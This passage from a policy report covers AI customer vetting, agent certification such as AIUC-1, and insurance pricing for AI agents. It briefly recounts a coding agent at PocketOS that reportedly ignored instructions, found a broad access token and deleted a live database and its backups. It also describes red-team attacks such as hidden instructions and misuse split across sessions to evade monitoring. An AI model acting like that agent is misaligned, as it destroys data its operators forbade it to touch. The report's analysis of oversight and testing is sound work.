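The checks became far more selective in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It named 11 outside organizations as launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to over 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more from more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before gaining access.

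Anthropic chose these organizations largely for the damage that an attack on them could do. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The possible damage indicates how much good the model might do at an organization, but one with poor controls can still rank high on this measure. Partners had to meet security requirements separately. The size of the possible damage would play a quite different role in a deployer score built to predict losses, since an insurer would charge more for it.

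Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a more standardized process, has since replaced this selection. The October 2026 version has three levels of access, and members of Project Glasswing are moving to the highest. The table gives the main differences.

| Level | Permitted work | Security controls the applicant must vouch for | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Multi-factor login and access keys replaced at least every seven days | No default limit |
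| Red Team Access | Authorized simulated attacks and the tools for them | Login that resists phishing, the same key replacement, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | All of the controls for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with protection against malware | Up to 25 |

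Applicants must also prove who they are. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. At the middle level, a company with its own team of testers must show that it has a serious security program. It can do this with, for instance, a current certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, or a program that has been paying outsiders to find flaws for at least a year. The company must also name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply evidence of skill, such as professional certifications or an edited test report. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government.

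OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak. It launched in May 2026 and gained two levels, Blue and Red, in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Red permits more advanced testing and is normally open only to organizations. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity overall. Buying its products doesn't guarantee approval. Individuals applying for Blue must pass a government ID check and log in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

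Both companies restrict what an approved customer may pass on to others. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal work and directs anyone with outside customers to a separate partner program. Anthropic requires separate approval for each product or service, and for now approves only those where the customer's clients can't give the model instructions or see its unedited output. A downstream developer that ignored these restrictions could lose its access.

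### What developers monitor

Anthropic continues to check customers after approving them, and requires those in its program to let it keep records of their use, although some organizations are exempt. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a sophisticated attacker can split the work into many harmless-looking tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Automated systems can recognize the pattern only if the records are kept long enough to compare, so Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period with Fable 5. Some of the misuse it has seen came from people who had stolen a business customer's login details.

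Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses found the retention hard to accept. Anthropic therefore designed an alternative with more than 100 customers, and as of September 2026 it planned to phase in the new system that autumn. The records would stay in storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems would scan them for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and send any warnings to the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee would need to see the records.

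This relies more on the deployer. If a password is stolen, a competent security team at a bank may well deal with it faster than Anthropic could. If the people misusing the model run the organization, the warning goes to them. The arrangement works only if the customer's staff respond well, and Anthropic would have less opportunity to observe whether they do.

OpenAI's automated checks can also block, slow or redirect requests from approved customers. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton likens Anthropic's program to banks' "know your customer" checks. A bank learns what is normal for each customer so it can spot unusual activity, and it looks harder at riskier customers. Helton is unsure whether Anthropic runs the program for safety or to protect itself from lawsuits after an attack.

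### Whether vetting is a private deployer score

The programs have much in common with a deployer score. They assess an organization's controls, staff and purposes, and sort applicants into levels that determine what each applicant may do. Approved and unapproved customers can send the same request and get different results.

But the assessment covers only the misuse of hacking abilities, whether by the customer or by someone who has stolen its login. Anthropic's published list of evidence doesn't include past mistakes made with AI, or how often staff overrule a model's answers. A law firm could pass and still send clients faulty contract summaries. The result also has little use outside the program. Approval doesn't even extend to an organization's other Anthropic accounts, and an insurer would learn from it only that the organization had reached a certain level.

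Some of the evidence is weaker than a third-party certificate because applicants vouch for their own security controls. Anthropic can check a few of these controls itself. For instance, it keeps a customer's workspace inactive until the settings meet the requirements, but it can't confirm from a settings page that an employer ran background checks. It also asks for links to public registers that it can consult independently. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its measures to prevent all misuse, but believes they meaningfully reduce the risk in combination with its other safeguards.

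The assessors also have commercial interests. Axios reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI sell their most powerful models without releasing them to the public. Both companies also sell security products, and some of the companies that want access are security vendors, so a developer could be deciding whether a competitor gets the best tools. Axios gives no example of a developer abusing this power, but an independent assessor would not have this conflict of interest.

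Vetting also has to cope with the large number of organizations that use AI, which is what made developers attractive to regulators. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need access to the strongest security tools. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, but reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the intended two weeks because of high demand. In June 2026 it predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without adequate safeguards. An organization that failed Anthropic's checks could then get a similar model from another company. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers refuse customers who have broken the rules before, but note that this would require a central register.

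### Refusals and appeals

An organization that loses access has few ways to contest the decision, and those Anthropic offers all go through Anthropic itself. The company reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence, and can still use the generally available models. An approved customer whose request was wrongly blocked can fill in a form, and Anthropic's safeguards team will review the block, as Anthropic (2026) told one customer by email.

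OpenAI's rules are stricter on this point. OpenAI says its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Individuals can lose approval automatically if they turn off the required account security. An earlier version of the contract, from when the program was called Trusted Access for Cyber, let OpenAI suspend a customer at its sole discretion without a refund. Under that version, giving false or outdated information in the application was a serious breach, and customers who broke the terms had to cover third-party claims.

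In 2026, for example, OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to apply again. One of them wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that their account was ruled ineligible in the new check after more than a month of approved use. Support staff confirmed the original fault but said they could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one. This is only one user's report, and there may have been a good reason for the refusal, but the user had no way to find out.

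Governments can also overrule the developers. In 2026, a US export-control directive suspended all access to Mythos 5, including for organizations Anthropic had already vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records in its release history that a set of US organizations later regained access with the government's approval. Those organizations could not have avoided the interruption by improving their own controls.

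An outside body could examine evidence in confidence, so it could hear appeals without revealing every check to a possible attacker. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent organization might eventually be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind, but it did not propose that such an organization review access decisions.

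## The case for scoring each AI system in the setting where it runs

A company can run one AI system safely and another recklessly. Suppose a bank has one agent that summarizes internal memos and another that sends payments, with no cap on the amount and nobody checking. A deployer score for the whole bank would combine their risks. If both agents ran on the same model, a model score would be the same for both. The third position is therefore to assess each AI system in the setting where it runs.

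The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, argued for this in July 2026. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that makes recommendations on financial regulation. AIUC told the board that testing a model cannot establish whether a bank has adequate controls on the agent it built from that model. A developer's certificates and test reports can inform the bank's decision, but somebody still has to examine the system as the bank has set it up. In the response, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest.

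AIUC proposes that the bank define an "operating envelope" for each high-risk system, meaning the tasks, users, data, tools and limits the bank has approved. In AIUC's example, an agent might issue an unauthorized refund. An assessor looks at the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the caps on transactions and the records of the agent's actions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The bank, not the tester, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

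AIUC also suggests recording how much money an agent can move and how fast, how sensitive its data is, and how long staff would need to notice and reverse a mistake. These details would capture much of the difference between Firm A and Firm B in the earlier example. As evidence of what an agent did, AIUC prefers a trace of its inputs, tool use and human approvals to the reasoning the model displays, which the model may not have followed.

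### RiskRubric's move from models to agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that works on cloud and AI security, started by rating models and later found that too narrow. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) introduced the Alliance's public scorecard, which graded more than 40 models from A to F. Each model received over 1,000 prompts that tested its reliability and over 200 that tried to make it misbehave. The grade combined scores for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation.

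In June 2026 the Alliance announced that it would also rate agents and MCP servers, which give models and agents access to outside tools. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, explained that businesses increasingly use models as parts of larger systems, so rating only the model misses much of what an attacker could target. Testers judge an agent on tasks from start to finish. Their checks on a server include whether an attacker could abuse its tools. The Alliance planned to launch the new platform in the third quarter of 2026.

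The Alliance's new scoring formula drops reputation, which had counted for 5% of the total and came closest to rating an organization. Catteddu wrote that the category had mixed up a vendor's track record with a model's behavior. The formula adds "excessive agency" at 16%, which measures whether a system stays within its limits. Security falls from 25% to 20% but still counts for more than any other category.

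The Alliance sets the scoring method, and outside organizations run the tests, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. They must keep their raw results for audit and disclose when they are scoring their own products. Each score has a confidence measure based on how many testers contributed, although several testers could miss the same problems.

A public grade for an agent still leaves out most of the setting where it runs. One retailer might let a customer-service agent see only order numbers, while another lets the same agent see bank details and issue refunds. A single grade for the agent can't describe the risk at both.

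### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC's own standard for agents, AIUC-1, covers more of the setting. It applies to a named system and includes requirements for the organization behind it. The July 15, 2026 release has 51 requirements in force, divided into six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Technical examples | Organizational examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limiting which data an agent can open, keeping customers' data apart | Policies on storing customer data and using it for training |
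| Security | 10 | Filtering inputs, blocking access to unapproved services | Reviewing access rights every quarter |
| Safety | 12 | Blocking harmful or off-topic answers | Defining the system's risks, approving releases |
| Reliability | 4 | Checking sources, capping transactions | Recording how the company fixed faults that testers found |
| Accountability | 15 | Logging the agent's activity, telling users they are dealing with AI | Plans for failures, a named approver for each type of change, checks on suppliers |
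| Society | 2 | Blocking requests for help with cyberattacks | Obtaining safety test results from the model's developer |

The standard requires less human oversight than a buyer might expect. AIUC makes it optional to flag risky outputs for human review and to let users intervene while the agent is working. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control. In principle, AIUC could certify an agent whose riskiest actions nobody approves, as long as its automatic limits worked. This may be reasonable, given Kroll and colleagues' doubts about human reviewers. But none of the 51 requirements covers how often staff overrule the agent, so a buyer can't infer from a certificate how many of the agent's errors people would catch.

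The two requirements on society concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main evidence for both is the model developer's own test results, so for the gravest risks, a certificate for the system depends on the developer's assessment of the model. In *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), a podcast interview by The Cognitive Revolution, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, said these checks were among the most contested parts of the standard. A business buying an agent may see little reason to pay for them, but one serious incident could set back the whole industry.

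### Tests and certificates

An assessment begins with choosing which systems to include. A company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, according to Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC accredited. Outside auditors then examine the controls. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate after reviewing all the material.

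The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every three months. Testers try to get the agent to give harmful or off-topic answers, make up information, use its tools without permission or obey hidden instructions. Kvist said the tests draw on a database of real incidents, such as the Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, and on research into how agents might fail.

In the first round, some types of attack succeed up to 25% of the time. Kvist said that failure rates often drop by 90% after the company adds safeguards, which would cut a 25% rate to 2.5%. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, who has invested in AIUC, pointed to research in which human testers got past every defense they faced by adapting their attacks. Kvist replied that testing had no clear stopping point. The 90% figure is good evidence that companies fix the faults AIUC finds, but weaker evidence about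 attacks AIUC hasn't tried.

An AIUC-1 certificate applies to a system, even when the publicity emphasizes the company. KPMG (2026) announced in August 2026 that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to achieve AIUC-1 certification. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, one of the firm's AI platforms, which went through more than 900 tests. A client can't conclude from the certificate that KPMG's other agents are safe.

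Auditors often examine the company that sells the agent rather than the one that deploys it. Kvist said that whoever builds the system pays for certification, whether that is a software company or a large business building its own. If the law firm in the earlier example bought a certified contract-reading agent, the auditors would have checked the vendor's plan for dealing with false answers, but not whether the firm's partners read the contracts. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recognizes this limit and distinguishes certification from an assessment of one particular use in its own environment.

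In late 2025, AIUC was experimenting with certificates for deployments at individual customers. A bank could have a customer-service voice agent tested with its own support policies and customers in mind. This would come closest to the third position, and Kvist called it the maximum level of assurance a business could get.

Other certificates can cover some of what AIUC-1 leaves out about the organization. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to check whether a vendor also holds ISO 42001, which certifies how an organization manages AI. KPMG holds both certificates. In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, launched a joint review. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that they were presenting it as the first comprehensive independent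 look at business risk from AI systems. The review combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established report on a service company's general controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

### The ElevenLabs policy

The first insurance policy based on AIUC-1 covered voice agents. ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices and a platform for building such agents, announced it on February 11. The company's agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The policy can cover losses, such as when an agent gives a customer incorrect information.

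The announcement doesn't give the failure rate in the tests, the insurer's name, the price or the maximum payout, so outsiders can't tell how risky the insurer judged the agents to be. It does show that an insurer was willing to base cover on tests of an AI system before there was much claims history.

The ElevenLabs platform differs from the agents customers build on it. Businesses had deployed more than three million of these agents, each with its own instructions and purpose. A customer that wants a certificate for its own agent must go through the certification process separately. ElevenLabs says its platform's safeguards take an agent up to 75% of the way to a certificate. One customer got a certificate in four weeks for an agent that answers property questions around the clock.

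### One company with several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that pass. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns money when companies seek certificates, so it might lose business if its tests are strict.

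Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. He adds that the vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit, since AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". A vendor could therefore certify its most cautious agent and advertise the result to buyers of its other agents.

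The founders reply that insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict. Kvist said that credit-rating agencies had no direct financial stake in the bonds they rated, whereas AIUC would lose money if agents it certified caused large losses. His favorite precedents are Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, which inspected houses, and Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded to test electrical products.

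But AIUC does not carry the insured risk the way Franklin's company did. Rajiv Dattani, the other founder on the podcast, said AIUC would become a managing general agent, a business that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers pay the claims. They also pay AIUC based on their profit from the policies, so AIUC would receive little or nothing if losses were large. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* names Beazley as one of the insurers behind the policies. Mindgard sells security tests for AI, so it has an interest in how companies get their agents tested.

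AIUC said at its launch that its policies covered losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. If an agent caused a loss of that size, the insurers would have to pay, while AIUC would lose commission and perhaps its relationship with them. Kvist said that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses and that it would go out of business. This is a real incentive, but a weaker one than AIUC would have if it had to pay claims as well as lose future income.

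AIUC's financial incentive to refuse weak agents depends on how its commission compares with its fees. The founders say certification costs five to six figures a year. Suppose AIUC charges $100,000 to certify a weak agent and expects a $200,000 share of the insurers' profits on a group of policies. If including that agent adds a 5% chance of losing the whole share, the expected cost to AIUC is $10,000, a tenth of the fee. AIUC would then have a financial reason to refuse the certificate only if it also cared about its reputation or about keeping its insurers.

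The reply is even weaker for agents that have a certificate but no insurance. The two are sold separately, and Dattani expects that many lower-risk products won't need insurance. AIUC wouldn't lose any commission if one of those uninsured agents failed. Insurance also covers losses only up to a limit, and Kvist accepts that the private market may be unable to carry the largest risks.

The founders' argument works better as a reason to trust the judgment of the insurers, who have their own money at stake and can replace an agency that certifies bad risks. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues for requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance, because insurers would then have capital behind their assessments of risk. AIUC makes the assessment while other companies supply the capital, so the quality of the arrangement depends on how well the insurers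 check AIUC's work.

AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assessors or test methods could give many institutions false confidence at once. It recommended that assessors disclose their conflicts of interest and that banks be free to choose other standards. Interviewed about the launch for *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), Kvist pointed out that independent bodies, not Toyota, run car crash tests. By that reasoning, buyers would have more reason to trust AIUC's tests if a body with no share in certification fees or insurance commissions ran them.

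### The cost of assessing every system

Separate assessments become expensive for a company with many agents. At a hypothetical $50,000 each, certifying 30 agents would cost $1.5 million a year, not including the cost of fixing any problems. The work involved also varies by customer. Dattani said AIUC's largest customer, with thousands of employees, needed only a few hours from its technical staff, while a customer with two or three employees needed much more help putting the required safeguards in place.

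Shared platforms reduce the cost when their safeguards carry over to each new agent, as ElevenLabs says its own do. Assessors can also focus on the systems that could do the most damage. AIUC recommends this to banks, and would let a bank's own staff do the review if they were competent and independent of the people who built and run the system. The memo summarizer might then need only a brief internal check, and the payments agent a full outside assessment.

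Scoring each system requires knowing which agents the company has and what each can do. A department might connect a harmless summarizer to a payment account without telling anyone, and the agent would still be listed as low-risk. An assessor relying on that list would have to examine how the company tracks its agents, which is part of a deployer score.

### Certificates that go out of date

An assessment describes a system on the day of the test. AIUC says that changes such as a different model, new instructions, added tools or permissions, weaker monitoring, a new group of customers or a newly discovered attack should prompt a new review. Several of these can happen without anyone modifying the agent's code.

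Quarterly tests reduce the problem but leave a gap. If an agent passed in January and its supplier replaced the model in February, the next scheduled test might not come until April. To cover the months in between, AIUC-1 requires a named person to approve important changes, including a new model, the removal of a safeguard, or any change that moves the system's results on the company's own tests by about 10%. The company must also test such changes before release.

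AIUC advises retesting only the parts that a change affects, which would be much cheaper than repeating the whole assessment. If a bank raised an agent's refund limit from $50 to $5,000, an assessor could retest the agent's payment controls without retesting its data-storage policy. This works only when the assessor can show that the other parts are unaffected. Replacing the model could mean repeating most of the tests, because a new model may change how the agent handles everything from hidden instructions to private data.

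AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, and the January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents, so two certificates issued a year apart may reflect different requirements. Zeltser tells buyers to find out which model versions, tools and data the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results. If a buyer later gives the agent access to a new database, the system changes again, and the vendor's next test may not cover that change.

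## How insurers assess and price a deployer

An insurer underwrites an application for AI cover by deciding whether to accept the company, on what terms and at what price. Until recently, few insurers asked about AI. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. In one survey they cite, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had mature governance for autonomous agents.

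Trout and colleagues propose a detailed method for improving underwriting. Many of them work for companies that could sell the resulting policies.

### The application

Suppose an online retailer wants insurance for an agent that handles refund requests. The underwriter would begin with what the agent does. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether it deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends refunds or pays them, how much of its work a person checks, and whether it works alone or with other agents. They also suggest asking how open-ended the job is and how far the agent's output departs from its input. Looking up an order number leaves less room for error than reading a complaint and deciding what the customer is owed.

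The underwriter would then assess the retailer itself, asking the questions about responsible staff described earlier and how well those people have managed AI risks before. Trout and colleagues think the answers are probably among the most useful an underwriter can get, though this is their judgment, not a result from claims data. They also list records the retailer should be able to produce.

| Kind of control | Records an underwriter would want | What they might reveal about the refund agent |
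|---|---|---|
| Technical | Access settings, version history, proof that staff can restore an earlier version, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring tools | Whether the agent can open bank details it doesn't need |
| Organizational | Test results from before launch, logs of incidents and near misses, plans for handling an incident | Whether anyone investigated the last wrong refund |
| Human review | Rules for passing a case to a person, how often staff overrule the agent, warnings to users | Whether reviewers ever reject a refund |

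Access settings and logs matter again if the retailer makes a claim. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each use of AI from 0 to 3 on three points: whether technical limits constrained the system, whether records show what it did, and whether the company has insurance that covers the loss. The paper discusses a 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS, where a coding agent reportedly had instructions to leave the live systems alone but found an access token with broad powers and deleted the live database and its backups. Limits that exist only as instructions get low scores because the agent can still break them. A $500 refund cap that the payment system enforces would therefore count for much more than an instruction not to pay over $500.

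An underwriter can't rely on the application form alone. According to Trout and colleagues, applicants often fill out such forms incorrectly, sometimes by mistake and sometimes on purpose. Like a certificate, the form can also go out of date quickly.

### Testing the agent

For these reasons, Trout and colleagues want underwriters to encourage or require technical tests and to repeat them regularly. In a performance evaluation, testers give the agent the kind of work it will do in deployment. At the retailer, they might run several thousand ordinary refund requests and count the wrong payments. Red teaming shows how bad a failure could get when someone tries to cause one. Testers should keep trying over long conversations, because an agent that refuses a request the first time may comply by the tenth. The procedure for passing a customer to a human may also fail under prolonged manipulation.

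Fault injection, which Trout and colleagues call chaos testing, suits groups of agents that work together. Testers corrupt one agent's output and watch how the others respond. If the agent that looks up orders reports a $20 purchase as $2,000, the refund agent might stop and alert someone, or it might refund the full $2,000. Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered the technique on their own systems.

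Trout and colleagues propose charging meaningfully less to applicants who give testers deeper access. But these tests mainly examine the AI system, and they show something about the deployer only if its staff take part. For example, a simulated fraud at two in the morning could show whether anyone at a retailer responds to alerts.

### The premium

The test results feed into a pricing formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

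The table applies it to the retailer, with invented numbers.

| Term | Meaning | Value for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of a claim | $3,000 |
| Probability | Chance that one request leads to a claim | 1 in 20,000 |
| Exposure | Requests the agent handles in a year | 200,000 |
| System factor | Adjustment for the agent's features and safeguards | 1.2, because it pays refunds itself |
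| Sector factor | Adjustment for the industry | 1.0 |
| Accumulation factor | Extra charge for the chance that one cause hits many policyholders at once | 1.1 |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium the insurer keeps | 10% |

The insurer can expect 10 claims a year, which would cost $30,000. The three factors raise this to $39,600, and dividing by 0.9 gives a premium of $44,000. The formula has no separate term for the insurer's own expenses, so the margin would have to cover those too.

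Insurers can estimate severity from past AI incidents and from similar losses that didn't involve AI. A chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. Red teaming gives an idea of the worst case. Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's revenue or size, but two companies of equal size may use AI very differently.

Probability is harder to estimate because there have been few claims. Trout and colleagues would use performance evaluations until a claims history builds up. Evaluations describe the current system, which matters when agents change every few months, but detecting rare failures takes very large tests. In a test of 1,000 refund requests, an agent that fails once in 20,000 requests would finish without a loss about 95% of the time, but an agent that fails once in 1,000 would also do so more than a third of the time.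 The less reliable agent would cost the insurer $600,000 a year, compared with $30,000 for the other.

The pricing formula has no separate term for the quality of the retailer's management. Trout and colleagues would account for governance and safeguards through adjustments like those in the system factor, with larger discounts for stronger protection. Some defenses against hidden instructions, for example, guarantee protection against certain attacks by keeping untrusted text separate from the commands that control the agent. Others try to recognize malicious text, and a creative attacker can get past them.

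Trout and colleagues cite as precedents cyber insurers, which offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers, whose premiums have differed by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. A 25% discount would save the retailer $11,000 a year. But the underwriter would have to avoid counting the same control twice. If the retailer's reviewers caught bad refunds during the evaluation, their work would already have lowered the estimated probability of a claim.

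### Usage data from developers and cloud companies

Much of this information already passes through the companies that host the models. Trout and colleagues want insurers to obtain it from developers and cloud companies, much as some car insurers collect data on how customers drive. The data could include:

- how much a company uses a model, and which version
- whether the developer's content filters are on, and how often they block a request
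- how often the company replaces its access keys
- which tools an agent calls, in what order, and how often it moves money or changes other systems
- whether the agent's work triggers human approval when it should
- whether the work is changing, for instance from customer support to financial advice

Light users would then stop subsidizing heavy ones. Assessment would also become cheap enough for insurers to cover more small businesses, as happened in cyber insurance after insurers began getting security data from cloud companies. Trout and colleagues expect full audits to continue for complex or high-risk uses.

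The developer's records would still leave out much of what happens at the deployer. They might show that an agent waited for approval, but not whether the person who approved the refund had read the request. If the retailer ran an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer would have no records to share. Customers may also object, since banks and law firms that disliked Anthropic's 30-day record-keeping might be even less willing to let a developer send information about their work to an insurer.

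### Pricing one task at a time

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Binyan Xu and colleagues propose pricing each episode, meaning one customer, one task and its trace, because the same action may be harmless for one customer and very costly for another. They would insure only agents with a defined role, limited permissions and a history of similar tasks. Without those limits, an insurer would need an impractical amount of data to learn which traces lead to losses.

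Their software sorts every action in a trace into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, making a payment or deleting. It then scores the action on five features: how hard it is to reverse, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it happened, and how clearly the log would connect it to a loss. Irreversibility multiplies all the rest:

Action score = irreversibility × weighted sum of the other four features

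Reading or searching has an irreversibility of 0, so its risk score is 0 regardless of the other features. Editing a file whose earlier versions are saved gets 0.1, sending an email 0.8, completing a payment 0.9 and permanently deleting data 1.0. Xu and colleagues say users should change these defaults to fit the deployer. A deletion that staff can undo gets 0.7, for example, so a company with good backups would get a lower risk score for the same mistake.

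The gate works less well when people are harmed by relying on what an agent tells them. The law firm's contract agent mostly reads, so most of its trace would score zero. The method also discounts losses from advice, because it is harder to prove that the advice caused them. Yet if a partner relied on a faulty summary, the firm could face a malpractice claim.

The software combines the action scores into one score for the trace, giving 60% of the weight to the average and 40% to the most dangerous actions. It converts this score into a probability of failure and estimates how much the insurer would pay:

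Expected claim = probability of a loss × strength of the evidence × (1 − customer's share) × average insured loss

The insured loss is the part above the deductible, up to the policy's limit. If a mistake would cost $50,000 and the policy has a $2,000 deductible and a $40,000 limit, the insured loss is $40,000. If the probability is 5%, the evidence score is 0.8 and the customer bears 20%, the expected claim is $1,280 ($40,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8).

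In the paper's example, a coding agent repairs some software and then changes a company's live database. Six of its 10 actions only read files or other information. The change to the database accounts for nearly all the risk, partly because the agent didn't try it on a copy first. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and the premium for this single task is $12,324, nearly twice as much. The premium is the sum of 105% of the expected loss, 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and $50 for administration. Xu and colleagues assume that having an engineer review a coding task costs about $80, so a review before the change would probably be much better value than the insurance. Their method can also trigger a review at that point.

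In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 episodes, an insurer that charged every customer of the same AI product one price misestimated expected loss by $17,700 on average. Using the customer, task and trace together cut the error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial customers received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. Low-risk customers in the simulation eventually left, and the price for everyone else rose.

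Xu and colleagues then applied the method to 1,000 real traces from coding agents. Sending an episode for review whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes by 72%, to about $3,100, and required reviews in 18.8% of episodes. A simpler rule that intervened whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool required reviews in 25.7% of episodes, and the average loss in the worst 5% was still about $5,000. More accurate prices changed who paid for these losses but didn't reduce them.

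Accurate prices didn't keep the insurer solvent either. In a separate simulation, premiums that included 30% of the average worst-case loss, as in the database example, covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of runs. Including the full amount raised that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

### How far the pricing test is circular

Xu and colleagues had no history of claims on AI agents to test their method against, so they used their own rules to generate losses for a simulated portfolio. The simulation draws a hidden probability of failure for each episode, then uses it both to generate the features of the trace, with a little random noise, and to calculate the correct expected loss. A method that reads the trace is therefore bound to do well, and theirs ranked episodes almost perfectly by the hidden probability, with a correlation of 0.948.

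Xu and colleagues reply that the pricing method is never given the hidden number or the task's outcome. That is a fair defense against the charge that the answers leaked into the test, but the test still assumes a close connection between trace and risk. The connection was much weaker in real data. On 5,000 traces from coding agents, the method scored 0.637 at separating failed tasks from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many failed coding tasks also cause no financial loss.

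The comparison also favors the new method. An insurer wouldn't need traces to know that a payments agent at a financial company puts more money at risk than an agent that looks up documents. In the paper, the average assets at risk range from $2,000 for customers who only read data to $250,000 for financial operations. Prices based only on the type of customer and task were more accurate than the single price, so part of the improvement comes from facts an ordinary application form could supply.

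The 72% reduction is less circular in one respect, because real agents produced the actions. But the customers, their assets and the dollar losses came from the researchers' rules. The researchers also assumed that human review would prevent a set share of the expected loss; nobody reviewed the agents' actions while they worked. If real reviewers were as inattentive as Kroll and colleagues expect, the reduction would be smaller.

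An audit offers some support for the rules. An expert checked 300 traces with suggested labels and accepted 295 unchanged, though seeing the suggestions may have made agreement more likely. The expert fully accepted the reasoning behind the estimated loss in 53.7% of cases and partly accepted it in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit supports the labels but not the dollar amounts. They describe their results as evidence about which approach to pricing works better, and say insurers shouldn't use the figures as final rates.

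The paper's method could still be useful to an insurer that replaced the invented losses with real claims. The mathematical argument for using more information doesn't depend on the simulation. If customers of one product have different expected losses, a single price can't be accurate for all of them. The paper doesn't show how much of the remaining difference comes from good management. Its customer profiles mainly describe what a deployer has at stake, with some allowance for how easily it can undo mistakes.

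### What existing policies exclude

Many insurers are removing AI-related cover from businesses' existing policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, introduced an exclusion that insurers can add to general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. The exclusion would probably make little difference to the retailer's wrong refunds, because general liability policies don't usually cover purely financial losses.

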